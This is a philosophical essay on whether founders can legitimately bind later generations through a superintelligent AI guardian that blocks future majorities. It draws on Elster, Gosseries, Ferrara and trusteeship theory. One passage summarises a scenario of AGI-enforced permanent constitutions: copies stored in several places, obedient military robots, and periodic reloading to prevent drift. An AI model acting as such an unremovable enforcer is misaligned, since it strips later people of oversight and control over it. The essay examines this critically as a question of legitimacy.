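# Binding later generations to an override they never agreed to, without assuming humanity is one self

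## What an override precommitment is and why its usual defence needs a single self

An override precommitment is a standing instruction to a guardian to block certain later human decisions, even if later people want them. The guardian is a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than any person or human institution, and it keeps applying the instruction after the people who gave it have died. The founders are those who gave the instruction, the people alive when their society adopts the override. A later generation is a group of people whom the override binds but who had no part in adopting it.

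No society has made an override precommitment, but constitutional theorists have long studied the problem of binding later generations. Constitutions bind people born after the drafting through entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change. Defenders of entrenchment have often described it as self-binding, in which a people that knows its own weaknesses limits what it can do later. This is also an obvious defence of an override. It depends on a claim of collective identity, that founders and later generations are one continuing agent.

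### Promises, contracts, laws and constitutions

A promise binds the person who makes it. The recipient can release the promiser, who can also always break the promise and accept the consequences. The founders' instruction binds people who promised nothing, and none of them can release the others. A contract needs the consent of at least two parties, who can also agree to cancel it. Later generations sign nothing, and by the time they object, the founders are not there to renegotiate. Ordinary laws are closer to an override because they also bind people who never voted for them, including people born long after the vote, but a later legislature can repeal them with the same kind of majority that passed them.

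The closest parallel to an override precommitment is a constitution that is hard to amend. In *Ulises revisitado*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster describes several ways to make amendment difficult. In Norway, one parliament proposes an amendment and another adopts it. Bulgaria requires the support of three quarters of all members of its assembly in three votes on three different days. Germany makes some provisions unamendable. Elster argues that even an unamendable clause does not strictly bind a society, because people can always act outside the constitution. Someone who fears that he will squander an inheritance can buy a certificate that he cannot cash for a year, but a society has nothing outside itself that could bind it in this way, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund.

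A working guardian would be the outside thing that Elster found missing. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell 2025), a dissertation on constitutional precommitment, sorts the objections to the idea into two problems. The "non-bindingness problem" is that a constitution is words on paper and cannot enforce itself. The "binding-others problem" is that the people it constrains are not the people who made it. A working guardian would solve the first problem but make the second much worse, because later people could no longer ignore the document.

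### The Ulysses model

The standard example of self-binding comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He follows the goddess Circe's advice and has his crew, who row with wax in their ears, tie him to the mast. He orders them not to release him until the ship is past the island, however hard he begs. Spinoza used the story in the seventeenth century to explain how a king can be subject to law. He held that the fundamental laws are the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks them are obeying him. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) opens its chapter on constitutions with Spinoza's passage.

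The political philosopher János Kis sets out the steps of the model in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). At time 1 the agent is calm and lucid. He foresees that at time 2 temptation or fear will cloud his judgement and defeat his will, so he authorises somebody else to block what he will then try to do. He identifies with the decision he makes at time 1 and disowns the one he expects to make at time 2. The constraint therefore increases his capacity to run his own life, because it lets his enduring, rational self govern a momentary, irrational one.

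A man who is tied up at somebody else's discretion has handed over control of his life, whatever his reasons. Ulysses avoids this danger by giving exact instructions. He tells the crew when to tie him and when to untie him, so they decide nothing and act as extensions of his own will. When the song is over, the same man comes down from the mast, and in Spinoza's telling he thanks them.

In a humbler example from Elster, Jeannette, a single mother earning close to the minimum wage, accepts a Friday invitation to a party where there will be crack cocaine. She gives the money she needs for the coming week's food and rent to the friend who is minding her children, and tells her not to hand it back before Monday, no matter how much she begs. The example has every element of the model, since Jeannette decides with a clear head, foresees the craving, and leaves her friend no room to interpret the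 order. The rent money is also her own, and she is the one who will need it on Monday.

Elster's first book on the subject, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), set five conditions for self-binding, which Rothwell lists. The agent carries out a decision at time 1 to make it more likely that he will carry out another at time 2. If the act changes his later options, it must not merely add new ones. The act must start a causal process in the external world, which rules out merely resolving to be strong. It must meet less resistance at time 1 than the later decision would have met without it. And it must be something the agent does, not something he leaves undone. Founders who switched on a guardian could meet nearly all of these conditions, but the first requires the person who decides at time 1 to be the same person who acts at time 2.

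### What fails when the later generation is a new party

A later generation is a new party if it is a separate agent, because binding it then means binding someone else. Some theorists deny that later citizens are a separate agent. Ronald Dworkin, whom Rothwell quotes, compared a political community to a team, whose victories and defeats belong to every member whatever that member contributed. If that comparison does not hold over centuries, and the people of year 150 are a new party, how much of the model is left?

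The founders can still be the clear-headed agent at time 1, and they may be as lucid as anybody has ever been. But people who reject the founders' plan are not lapsing, because to lapse is to fall away from a plan of one's own. Jeannette's craving counts as a lapse because she had a plan for the money, and these people had no such plan. They may still be panicked, cruel or badly wrong, but somebody has to show that by arguing about what they propose to do, because their disagreement with the founders doesn't prove it either way.

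However exact the founders' instruction is, it now works against the people it binds. Ulysses stayed free when his crew followed his exact orders because the orders were his own. A guardian that follows the founders' orders exactly carries out the founders' will, which does nothing for the freedom of people who gave it no orders. The model therefore fails because it requires the person who gives the orders and the person bound by them to be the same. The lapse and the instruction then no longer justify the override either, because they could do so only if that requirement was met.

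In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) opens with a question he puts to his students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The crew can at least presume it is the earlier one, since he told them beforehand which of his orders would be bad. When a guardian faces a new party, the instructions come from one set of people and the protests from another. The founders spoke first, but that alone is not a reason to trust them more.

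Gratitude from later generations would not show that they had bound themselves. A defender might expect them to be grateful, as Ulysses was to his crew, and perhaps they would be. A stranger pulled back from a ledge may also be grateful to the passer-by. His gratitude is some evidence that the act was good for him, but it does not make the act something he did to himself. There is also reason to be careful with this kind of gratitude. In the 1979 book, Elster rejected the idea that parents' power over a child is justified if the child later agrees with them, arguing that almost any upbringing could be extended until it produced its own approval. The gratitude of people who, like their parents, had grown up under a guardian would be open to the same suspicion.

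Kis is one of two recent writers who have tried to loosen the model, and thinks that precommitment requires neither a clouded mind nor an exact instruction. Perfectly rational people still disagree, so they need a procedure for deciding together. They have reason to commit themselves to the one most likely to reach correct decisions, even if it gives power to representatives who don't take instructions from them. This improves on the original model for a single political community. But Kis keeps a single subject of precommitment, a collective agency that owns the decisions made in its name, and a new party is by definition not part of that subject.

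Rothwell goes further and denies that commitments have to be self-chosen. On her view, a constitution's commitments belong to the present generation whether or not anyone alive chose them, so there is no problem of binding others. She may be right about the concept of commitment. But she also says that constitutional precommitment is undemocratic and is supposed to be, and that being necessary does not make it democratically legitimate. Her account therefore doesn't settle whether the founders had the right to impose an override.

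### Elster's change of mind

Elster did a lot to popularise the Ulysses comparison, but he has since withdrawn much of it. In 1979 he suggested that periodic elections could be seen as the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. But he also concluded in the same book that later generations have no obligation to feel bound by their predecessors and no legitimate right to bind their successors. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) largely accepts a criticism of the first book by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster calls this too stark, but nearer the truth than the view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He adds that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

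One of his examples in *Ulises revisitado* begins in 1789, when Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the French constituent assembly was sitting. In response, the constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature asked for or authorised it. The king had no part in making that rule. In another example, an assembly protects property rights by a simple majority and provides that only two thirds of a later legislature may change them. The majority is binding the minority, although the assembly appears to bind itself, and where few people have the vote, a minority of the population may be binding later majorities. A faction with 51% support that expects to lose ground can also use its last majority to make its opponents win 67%. Founders who feared that opinion would shift would have the same motive for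 adopting an override, which is a much stronger instrument.

Some of the cases are benevolent. American occupation forces wrote Japan's constitution of 1946, and the Western powers pressed West Germany to adopt a decentralised structure in 1949 to keep nationalism from returning. Elster allows that outsiders, or a minority of framers, may be trying to protect a people from itself. He still classes this as binding others, whether or not the people bound benefit. An override imposed on a new party is also a case of binding others.

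Elster has two further reasons for doubting the collective "self". In *Ulysses Unbound*, he argues that a person has a part that plans for the long term and can restrain the rest, whereas the groups in a society stand side by side, and none has an inherent claim to speak for the general interest. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2006), he argues that a legislature writing rules for future legislatures can bind "itself" in a loose sense, because it carries on, but a convention that disbands after writing a constitution has no enduring self to bind. Founders who have all died resemble the convention.

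Stephen Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, finds the difficulty already present at the founding. Ulysses could order his crew to tie him to the mast because he was already their captain and they deferred to him. A scattered population with no agreed way of deciding cannot give orders this way, so the founders would need a prior rule by which an instruction counts as theirs. Holmes still accepts constitutional restraints. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) had asked how the consent of the governed can be reconciled with an arrangement that pre-empts their later consent. As Kis summarises him, he answered that a group cannot decide anything while its decision procedure is always open to change. That argument supports settling how later people will decide, but an override settles some of what they may decide.

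Elster still accepts some cases of political self-binding. He counts the Hungarian constituent assembly of 1989–90 as explicitly binding itself when it created a constitutional court with power to strike down parliament's own legislation. By the same reasoning, founders could bind themselves to a guardian for the rest of their lives. This defence weakens as founders die and other people replace them, and it no longer covers anyone once the last founder has died.

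### Whether an override is wise, just or legitimate

Losing the Ulysses defence does not show that an override would be wrong. An override is wise if things would go better with it than without it, which depends on how reliable the guardian is and how bad the decisions it blocks would have been. It is just if it gives people what they are owed, including minorities and people not yet born. Legitimacy, the right to rule, is separate from both. A reader might think the provisions of Japan's constitution prudent and its rights fair, and still want to know what entitled an occupying army to write it. Similarly, a parliament with the right to legislate can pass a law that is both foolish and unjust.

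The self-binding argument was meant to show that an override is legitimate, so its failure matters even to someone convinced that an override would save lives. An override puts later people in subjection, which means they are under another's commands and not just affected by what others did. Founders who cut down a forest affect the people who come after them, but they rule those people if they also leave a guardian with orders to prevent replanting. An override therefore threatens generational sovereignty, each generation's ability to live under rules of its own choosing, which Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine defended in the eighteenth century.

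Rothwell divides the usual accounts of legitimacy into those based on people's actual consent and those based on what people would or ought to consent to, given the reasons that apply to them. Later generations have not consented to an override, but the second kind of account allows for justifications that don't treat humanity as a single self. These include trusteeship, which is holding power for the benefit of others within limits set by that purpose, and justice between generations, where restraining some people protects those who come after them. They also include the protection of basic rights, such as the right not to be killed, enslaved or silenced, which each person holds against everyone, including majorities. Any defence on these grounds has to address reasonable disagreement, which persists among informed people arguing in good faith, and Jeremy Waldron's objection that entrenchment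 merely lets earlier opinions defeat later ones.

### Four test cases

The founders adopt an override in year 0. In year 150 they are all dead, and nobody alive had a say in adopting it. A 60% majority, voting by the ordinary procedures of its time, decides to do one of the following, and the override requires the guardian to stop it.

- Case A: strip a 5% minority of legal protection.
- Case B: abolish elections for good.
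- Case C: use up a resource that people born later will need.
- Case D: permit, after long debate, a voluntary change to human motivation that the founders thought ruinous.

The majority is set at 60% because that would be enough to lawfully rewrite the constitution in some countries and just short in others. In Elster's survey, three fifths of parliament can amend the French constitution without a referendum, while many other countries require two thirds. No majority of any size can change an override unless the founders provided a way to do so. The 40% who voted the other way also belong to the new party, and some of them may welcome the guardian.

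The cases differ in who loses. In case A, the losers are living people who can vote but are too few to win. In case B, the voters give up their own power and that of everyone after them. In case C, the losers do not exist yet. In case D, nobody has to undergo the change, and because the debate was long, the founders' defenders cannot easily attribute the result to a temporary lapse of judgment.

Elster deliberately left cases like D out of his account because he thought they had no counterpart in constitutional precommitment. A footnote in *Ulises revisitado* describes people who foresee a lasting change in their desires and try to guard against it. Some try to prevent the change, as when someone refuses a first cigarette, and others try to prevent themselves from acting on the new desires. For the second kind, he cites Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, who arranges to give away the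 land he will inherit and asks his wife to hold him to it after his ideals have faded. An override that covered case D would be a constitutional counterpart of the first kind, except that the founders would be trying to prevent a change in other people's desires rather than their own.

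## Whether an earlier generation can rule a later one, and what the later one can object

Jefferson and Paine complained that the dead rule the living. Some political philosophers reply that the dead cannot rule anybody. If they are right, people who live under an old constitution are not ruled by those who wrote it, and nobody has to show that the writers had a right to rule them. The same reply would answer the complaint against an override precommitment, unless the presence of a guardian changes the argument.

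### Why the dead may be unable to rule

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argued in 2013 that it makes no sense to speak of one people exercising legal power over a future people. In his view, a law applies only as long as the government in power affirms it, and "only the future can enforce the law on the future." Later people are free to change the laws they inherit, so if they leave one alone, that is presumably because they want it.

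Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, reaches a similar result by comparing generations with countries. He takes ruling to mean both prescribing and enforcing. States sometimes prescribe for conduct outside their borders, as when France's criminal code covers acts by French nationals abroad. A state can enforce such a rule without sending police abroad, either by punishing the offender if he comes home or by seizing something he owns there, such as a house whose rent he collects from abroad. The first method works because people can cross borders, and the second because they can benefit from property in another country.

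Neither method works between generations whose lives never overlap. Goods last through time, so a generation could take something away from its successors in advance. But a punishment has to follow the offence, and by then everyone who might have imposed it is dead. Gosseries imagines an Armenian law of 2021 that orders special commemorations of the genocide in 2115 and 2215, and that the Armenians repeal in 2114. He thinks it is not absurd to say that the law purported to apply to them until then. But the people who passed it can do nothing about the repeal, and he does not think that bequeathing a rule to later generations amounts to ruling them.

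Gosseries accepts that some inherited rules are very hard to repeal, but he attributes the difficulty to living people. If some citizens want to amend an old constitution and others stop them, the second group is upholding it. A country that wants to repudiate a debt contracted by a generation now dead has to face living creditors. He also finds it plausible that the living implicitly re-enact every old rule they leave in place, which would mean they prescribe the rules as well as enforce them. He allows one partial exception, enforcement by deprivation, in which a generation removes the means of breaking its rule, though he thinks this stretches the word "enforcement" quite a bit.

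### The living as intermediaries of the dead

Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) accept that living people have to do the enforcing, but deny that this settles who rules. Their first example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Latham Sholes introduced in the 1870s and typists still use because switching would cost too much. Sholes constrained them, but they are not subject to his will, because he never commanded them. An employee of a small family shop is subject to her bosses' will if they forbid her to use the bathroom outside scheduled breaks, because they have given her an order and expect it to guide her, and she complies.

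Now suppose that she works for a large corporation, where a line manager passes on the same order from senior management. She is subject to the senior managers too, but only because the line manager accepts their instructions and makes her follow them. Magaña and González-Ricoy think the dead can rule in the same indirect way. On what they call the Mediated Subjection View, one generation subjects another that it never meets when three conditions hold:

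- The earlier generation seeks to guide later people's behaviour through legal norms, rules or directives.
- Later officials, such as judges, abide by these norms and treat them as giving reasons and guiding action.
- The officials have the effective power to enforce the norms, by coercion if necessary.

The United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, meets all three conditions. The founders meant it to last, Supreme Court justices work within its terms and often cite the founders' intentions, and the courts can enforce it. The justices may follow the text out of habit or self-interest, or because their colleagues do, rather than because they care what the founders wanted.

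Founders can have authority over later officials even though, as a sceptic will point out, those officials can always stop obeying. Magaña and González-Ricoy agree that the founders' authority would vanish if everybody alive withdrew support at once. But all the line managers in a firm could also stop obeying at once, and nobody concludes that senior management has no authority in the meantime. A legal system also becomes harder to depart from the longer it has been in use, which is how nineteenth-century patent law could still constrain new technologies in the early 2000s. Beckman is therefore too quick to say that people who keep an old law must want it.

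The sceptic also has an argument about legal validity. Legal philosophers who follow H. L. A. Hart hold that a rule counts as law in a society only if it meets a standard that the society's own officials accept, the "rule of recognition". Beckman infers that later people are subject only to laws they affirm themselves. Magaña and González-Ricoy reply that the standard can have any content, and that officials may well accept one that refers them to a document written centuries ago.

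Their reply defeats the claim that rule by the dead is incoherent, but it concedes a lot, because the living keep a veto. It also makes subjection to the dead a matter of degree. The dead have less control where a constitution is easy to amend, or where judges read it as a "living tree" that grows with society. They have more where the text is rigid and detailed and judges look for the drafters' intentions. Even then they have less control than a living ruler, because they cannot threaten an official who disobeys. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, still holds that governing people requires de facto authority over them, which is the ability to get them generally to comply, whether or not one has a right to their compliance. Beckman also holds that one generation is unlikely ever to have this authority over another.

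### What changes when the enforcer outlives its makers

None of these writers has a superintelligent guardian in mind, so applying their arguments to one is an inference. The sceptics assume that a rule's dead authors have left nothing in place that can respond when people break it, but a guardian could respond. Magaña and González-Ricoy report that Gosseries once considered a similar case. He conceded that a generation could, in a sense, enforce its laws on the future if it could set "intelligent time bombs" that react to later events and that later people cannot reach, but he dismissed the idea as too far-fetched. Magaña and González-Ricoy answered that human officials already play this part. A guardian fits the description much better than a judge does, because the people it constrains cannot replace or persuade it.

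A guardian would also take away the veto that Magaña and González-Ricoy left to the living. Even if every judge, police officer and citizen rejected the override in year 150, the guardian would still block them. The sceptics' test, as Magaña and González-Ricoy state it, is that if one party's norms prevail in every conflict with another's, only the first party has de facto authority. The sceptics say that the living always prevail in the end under an ordinary constitution. But the founders would prevail under a guardian on every matter the override covers, so by the same test they would have the authority. The idea of implicit re-enactment fails as well, because leaving a rule in place is no evidence that people endorse it if they cannot repeal it.

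A guardian would be more than an obstacle like the keyboard, because it would respond to what people decide. It would have an instruction about which decisions are permissible, judge whether a given decision falls under it, and use force if it did. People would learn what it blocks and plan around it, and prudent compliance of this kind is enough for Magaña and González-Ricoy. If people refused even that, their situation would resemble being held at gunpoint. The two philosophers set that case aside, but they still regard it as a form of subjection, so it would hardly help someone defending the guardian.

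Beckman could still object that the guardian has the authority in year 150, and that the founders, being dead, have no power. If the guardian follows exact orders, this is like saying that an employee is ruled only by the line manager and not by the people who give the manager orders. If the guardian has wide discretion, Beckman may be right, and the later generation's real ruler would be a machine. In both cases, the later generation lives under commands it did not give and cannot withdraw.

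*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes how a dominant world power could make a constitution last indefinitely. The power would first build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It would then give the AGI the means to do so, for instance by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that do not. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy it. Finally, because the working systems would keep learning and might drift, it would periodically reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals. The essay compares this check to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving interpretation to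 the Supreme Court. Forethought's shorter summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, also makes the ghosts' views decisive.

These steps would remove most of what limits past generations' control over later ones in Magaña and González-Ricoy's account. A reloaded original leaves little room for a living-tree reading, and robots that obey the constitution do not have to be persuaded or threatened. Forethought describes death as a natural limit on entrenched power, because new generations eventually replace the people who hold it. With a guardian, that limit would no longer apply to the founders' instructions, even though the people living under them would still die and be replaced.

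The founders would not have to be conquerors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers commitments that states could make by agreement.

In one example from this 2025 paper, two countries sign a treaty that verifiably restricts what their automated militaries can do. In another, a third-party "treaty bot" enforces the deal. Such agreements could persist even if both parties came to regret them. These arguments concern what AI could do in principle, and they assume that developers can give an AGI a goal and make it keep that goal. Forethought is not confident that AGI-enforced institutions will come about. If they do, their founders could include a procedure for amending the constitution, so a permanent override would be the founders' choice rather than a result of the technology.

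### The later generation's complaint

In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, Jefferson wrote that by the law of nature "one generation is to another as one independent nation to another". On his view, the Americans of 1789 had no more right to legislate for those of 1889 than France had to legislate for Americans, even if the laws were excellent. He wanted laws to lapse after 19 years unless the living renewed them. Paine also attacked the "manuscript assumed authority of the dead".

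Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, states Jefferson's problem as one about people who must obey laws that they had no hand in making and have little chance to repeal. Having had no hand in making the laws cannot be the whole complaint, because that is true of every child born into a democracy. The child's position is acceptable because she will grow up to share in the power to change those laws. Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, distinguishes two requirements of democratic legitimacy. People should be able to take part in decisions about law and policy, and to determine the rules that structure the political framework. The citizens of year 150 might vote on many things, which would largely satisfy the first requirement, but they could never determine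 the rules on the matters the override covers, as the second requires.

Even people who agree with the founders can make this complaint. In case A, the guardian gives the outvoted 40% the result they wanted, but they would have got it whether or not they had voted for it. They may reasonably accept that loss of control in exchange for the result, and the threatened minority may accept it even more readily. The complaint shows that somebody owes these people a justification. It does not show that an override is always wrong, since police who stop a man from killing his neighbour also take away some of his control over his life.

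### One people across time, or a series of peoples

In his 2023 book *Sovereignty Across Generations*, the political philosopher Alessandro Ferrara argues that living voters may amend their constitution in important ways but may not alter its basic design. On his sequential view, all the generations of a people co-author its constitution, and the living voters are only one segment of that people. He rejects what he calls the serial view, which he traces to Condorcet, Jefferson and Paine. On that view, each generation takes over the constitution as a new owner takes over a house or a car, with no duty to use it as the previous owner did.

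Pellegrino (2025), in an article criticising Ferrara's book *Sovereignty Across Generations* and sharing its title, explains how this limit on amendments works. An amendment has to fit the will of past generations, which is "thick" because the constitution records their specific commitments. It also has to fit the presumed will of future generations, which is "thin" because we can presume only that they will want the same autonomy as their predecessors. Ferrara calls the underlying principle vertical reciprocity, which requires terms of cooperation that all generations of the people could accept as free and equal.

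Much of his case rests on what he thinks would happen otherwise. He imagines six successive generations that each overhaul the constitution, moving from a presidential to a parliamentary system or from two chambers to one. He argues that a constitution that changes this often no longer stands above ordinary law. He adds that the serial view gives no grounds to condemn a generation that encroaches on its successors' rights for its own benefit, and that it makes projects lasting several generations impossible.

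A defender of an override might appeal to this theory. Ferrara wants a constitutional court to represent the entire people across time, and a guardian could claim the same role. But the theory depends on a people that spans generations and whose will takes priority over the will of whoever is alive, though Ferrara does not treat this people as a single mind like Ulysses. A later generation regarded as a new party does not belong to that people. Ferrara's account also supports an objection from the new party. He holds that a constitution makes a people, so a change of regime creates a new political identity. If the population of year 150 breaks with the founders' project, it seems by that standard to have become another people, and it is unclear why the old people's will should still limit it.

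Santoro (2025) argues against the idea of reciprocity itself in *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression*. Future generations do not exist yet, so they cannot be parties to an agreement. The living can take on obligations towards them but cannot bind them to do anything in return. Santoro warns that sequential sovereignty may become a form of temporal domination.

Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, defends the serial view with two arguments, which he introduces by asking what should bind a constitutional court. The argument from the last word concerns the court's own recent rulings. If the court changes its mind about a provision it ruled on a year ago, it should explain why, but the earlier ruling has no authority over it as a matter of legitimacy, just as a patient's latest instructions about her medical care replace her earlier ones if she is still lucid. The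 argument from the living word concerns what the polity meant by the provision a century ago. Gosseries holds that people should have power over a decision roughly in proportion to how much it affects them, so if decisions made now cannot significantly affect the dead, the dead should have no power over them.

The last-word argument is a problem for the Ulysses defence even if humanity is one self. In that case, the majority of year 150 speaks for the same agent as the founders did, and has spoken more recently. The founders' word would prevail only if the later majority were not lucid, which would be hard to maintain in case D. If the later generation is instead a new party, the living-word argument applies to it. Some philosophers think that present decisions can affect the dead, but even they would have trouble giving the dead a veto if power should be proportional to how much each person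 has at stake. That principle also gives weight to people not yet born, so it still limits what the living may do.

Gosseries agrees that constant upheaval across the six generations may be wasteful and damaging, but he denies that it is illegitimate. He offers the opposite case, in which each generation keeps an inefficient and perhaps unfair system that an unwise first generation set up. That would not be illegitimate on Ferrara's view either, and Gosseries does not hold this against him, because a theory of legitimacy is not meant to settle everything. The living may have good reasons to follow the amendment rules they inherit, such as predictability and peaceful transitions, but they do not owe it to the founders to do so.

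This position is easy to hold about an ordinary constitution, where the living can weigh stability against change and decide. Under an override, the founders have already made that decision for them. Gosseries distinguishes between leaving later people certain institutions, constraining what they do with those institutions, and claiming that they should feel bound as a matter of legitimacy. A guardian could constrain people completely even if none of them felt bound.

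### Founders' privilege

Pellegrino objects that Ferrara's theory gives the founders a standing that no later generation can have: they alone give the people its political identity, they alone can legitimately write a constitution from scratch, and their project limits every later generation without being limited by an earlier one. Ferrara does let a later generation go further than the founders' will allows, provided that subsequent generations accept the change. Pellegrino replies that this makes the later generation's act legitimate only in retrospect, so its members may never find out whether they were entitled to act. A guardian would prevent even retrospective legitimacy, because subsequent generations cannot come to accept a change that never took effect.

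Jürgen Habermas made a similar complaint about John Rawls, whose theory Ferrara builds on. He objected that citizens in Rawls's just society cannot repeat the act of founding. Rawls answered that not every generation has to be a founding one. People have full political autonomy if they live under a reasonably just constitution, understand and endorse it, and revise it as circumstances require. Pellegrino thinks Ferrara cannot use this answer, because Ferrara treats founding as the act that fixes a people's identity and admits that later electorates are never fully sovereign. A defender of an override would have a different problem with the answer, because Rawls's citizens can revise their constitution.

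Pellegrino's second objection is that no generation could reasonably accept an order with no legitimate way out. In place of Ferrara's principle, he proposes that a constitutional change is legitimate if it respects the ideals and principles that all generations could reasonably accept, assuming each wants as much political agency as is compatible with the same agency for every other. The founders' project no longer constrains change, and each generation is limited only by the equal freedom of the others. In practice that means later generations, since nothing it does can reduce the agency of the dead. A generation may start again from nothing, provided it does not encroach on its successors' freedom and rights. Pellegrino accepts that this permits some of the upheaval Ferrara fears.

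This principle does not depend on a people having a single will, so a new party could accept it. It applies most clearly to case B, because a majority that permanently abolishes elections takes from later generations the power it has just used. It may also rule out case C, if people without the resource would have few real choices left. Case D looks permissible unless the change would damage people's ability to govern themselves. The principle helps less with case A, because equality between generations does not guarantee equality within one.

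Pellegrino's principle applies to the founders too, since adopting an override exercises constitutional power over later people. An override that only stops a generation from ending self-government could leave every generation, including the founders, with the same powers. An override that covers case D would not, because it would deny later generations the founders' freedom to decide how human motivation should develop. But the principle is about what a generation may legitimately do. It does not follow that anyone may use force against a generation that oversteps, or that the founders may choose who does.

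### Tacit consent with nowhere to go

The complaint would no longer hold if later people consented. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by remaining in its territory. As Bertram explains, Michael Otsuka uses this idea in his book *Libertarianism Without Inequality* to solve Jefferson's problem. On Otsuka's view, earlier generations can bind later ones if and only if the later ones tacitly consent, which they can do by continuing to live under the laws.

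David Hume objected that most people have no real alternative to staying where they are, so staying does not show consent. Otsuka replies that residence would count as consent only if the world's resources had been redistributed on egalitarian lines and people could choose among many different political societies. No existing state meets these conditions, but one can imagine a world in which they are met.

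Under a worldwide guardian, someone who rejected the override could not escape it by moving to another society, however many there were, because none could differ on the matters the override covers. Gosseries (2015), in *Les générations, le fleuve et l'océan*, observes that people can migrate between territories but cannot leave the period between their birth and their death. He mentions in a footnote that this lack of a "generational exit" may matter for democratic theory, but does not develop the point. It matters for tacit consent because people who cannot leave their own time can show dissent by leaving only if they can move to a place without the override.

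If the founders exempted part of the world from the override, a majority there could do to its minority what case A describes, and people there could use up a resource that everybody in the world will need, as in case C. The override therefore has to apply everywhere to work, and tacit consent cannot justify that, though it might justify a modest override in one society among many.

Widespread approval would not be a good substitute for consent. Forethought expects that people with sufficiently advanced technology could choose the preferences of the AI systems they create and probably of their own children. People might then support their regime because someone had designed them to. Elster distrusted children's gratitude when their upbringing had produced it, and there would be more reason to distrust approval that someone had designed.

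Bertram suggests that one can also respond to conditions as demanding as Otsuka's by taking them as a sign that legitimacy never depended on consent, and looking for its source elsewhere.

### What a justification has to show

*Constitutions and Future Generations* raises three questions about rigid constitutions: whether they bind later generations, whether the reasons for binding them outweigh generational sovereignty, and on which issues they do. A rigid constitution with a working guardian does bind later generations, so the second and third questions remain.

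Reasons for outweighing generational sovereignty must hold even for people who regard the founders as strangers, so they can't rest on the founders' claim to speak for a people that includes everyone born since. The reasons must also have applied to the founders, who would otherwise be claiming a privilege. Even if the vote in case A was wrong, a defender of the override must still explain why people who died long before it were entitled to appoint a guardian to stop it.

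The answer may also differ from one issue to the next. In case B, the voters of year 150 might be able to accept a reason to protect elections without sharing any of the founders' other opinions. In case D, however, the later majority rejects the founders' opinion about what would be ruinous.

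## Trusteeship over people who never conferred it

Founders who cannot claim to be binding themselves might claim to be looking after other people. Parents, executors and pension managers all hold power for somebody else's benefit, and the trust developed in English law for this purpose. A trust normally benefits someone other than the person who sets it up, and the beneficiary need not agree to it or even exist yet. An override that worked like a trust would therefore not depend on humanity being one self.

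### The parts of a trust

In a private trust, the settlor hands over property, often by will, and states its purpose. The trustee controls the property but must use it for the beneficiary and within that purpose. He owes a duty of loyalty, which forbids him to use his position for his own ends, and a duty of care, which requires him to manage the property competently. If he breaches either duty, the beneficiary can sue him. The settlor usually has no further role and may be dead.

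An agent, such as a member of Ulysses's crew, acts on the instructions of a principal, who can change the instructions or dismiss the agent. A legal guardian decides for a ward who cannot manage his own affairs, such as a small child, and only while the incapacity lasts. The guardian of an override would be a guardian in this legal sense only if the people it overruled were incompetent. A trust, however, can serve a competent adult who did not write its terms, so it suits a defender of an override, who needs a power over competent people that they did not grant.

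### From caring for later people to overruling them

The argument from trusteeship has five steps:

1. What the founders do will greatly affect people who cannot yet speak for themselves.
2. Anyone with that much power over such people must use it for their benefit, as a trustee would.
3. A trustee must protect what she holds, and if she will not live long enough to do so, she may appoint a successor and give it instructions.
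4. Some decisions by later majorities would destroy what the founders hold for all later people.
5. The founders may therefore instruct a guardian to block those decisions.

Almost anyone who thinks the living owe something to posterity will accept the first two steps. The problem is that the third and fourth together turn a limit on what the founders may do into a power over what the beneficiaries may do. A trustee's duty not to squander my money does not give him the right to stop me from squandering it once it is mine. The defender has to show that what the majority in year 150 wants to dispose of does not belong to that majority, or does not belong to it alone.

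If the founders are the trustees, nobody appointed them. Trusteeship may not require appointment, since a person who finds an abandoned child has duties that nobody gave her. But a trustee must be loyal to the beneficiaries, so the founders would have to leave out of the override anything they wanted for their own sake, including their ideals about how people should live. The founders would also be dead by the time any beneficiary could complain.

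If the guardian is the trustee, the founders are the settlors. The trustee is then still present in year 150 and can be held to account, provided someone has the power to do so. Settlors, however, can put into trust only what they own. The founders could leave farms, machines and money in trust, but an override restricts the political power of people born a century later, and it is hard to see how the founders could have owned that.

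### Locke's question about who judges

Locke treated government as a trust in the *Second Treatise* of 1689. He called the power to make laws "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends", and held that legislators who plainly neglect or oppose those ends forfeit the power, which returns to the people who gave it. He argued that the people judge whether this has happened, because anyone who appoints a deputy must keep the power to discard him when he fails in his trust.

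Locke held that once a society has given the power to make laws to an assembly and its successors for ever, that power cannot return to the people while the government lasts, unless the rulers forfeit it. A defender of an override could therefore argue that nobody may dismiss a guardian that keeps to its purpose, because it has forfeited nothing. But Locke left it to the people to judge whether a ruler has kept to the purpose. He thought the body of the people was the proper umpire in a dispute over how far the trust extended, since they had conferred it and knew what they meant by it.

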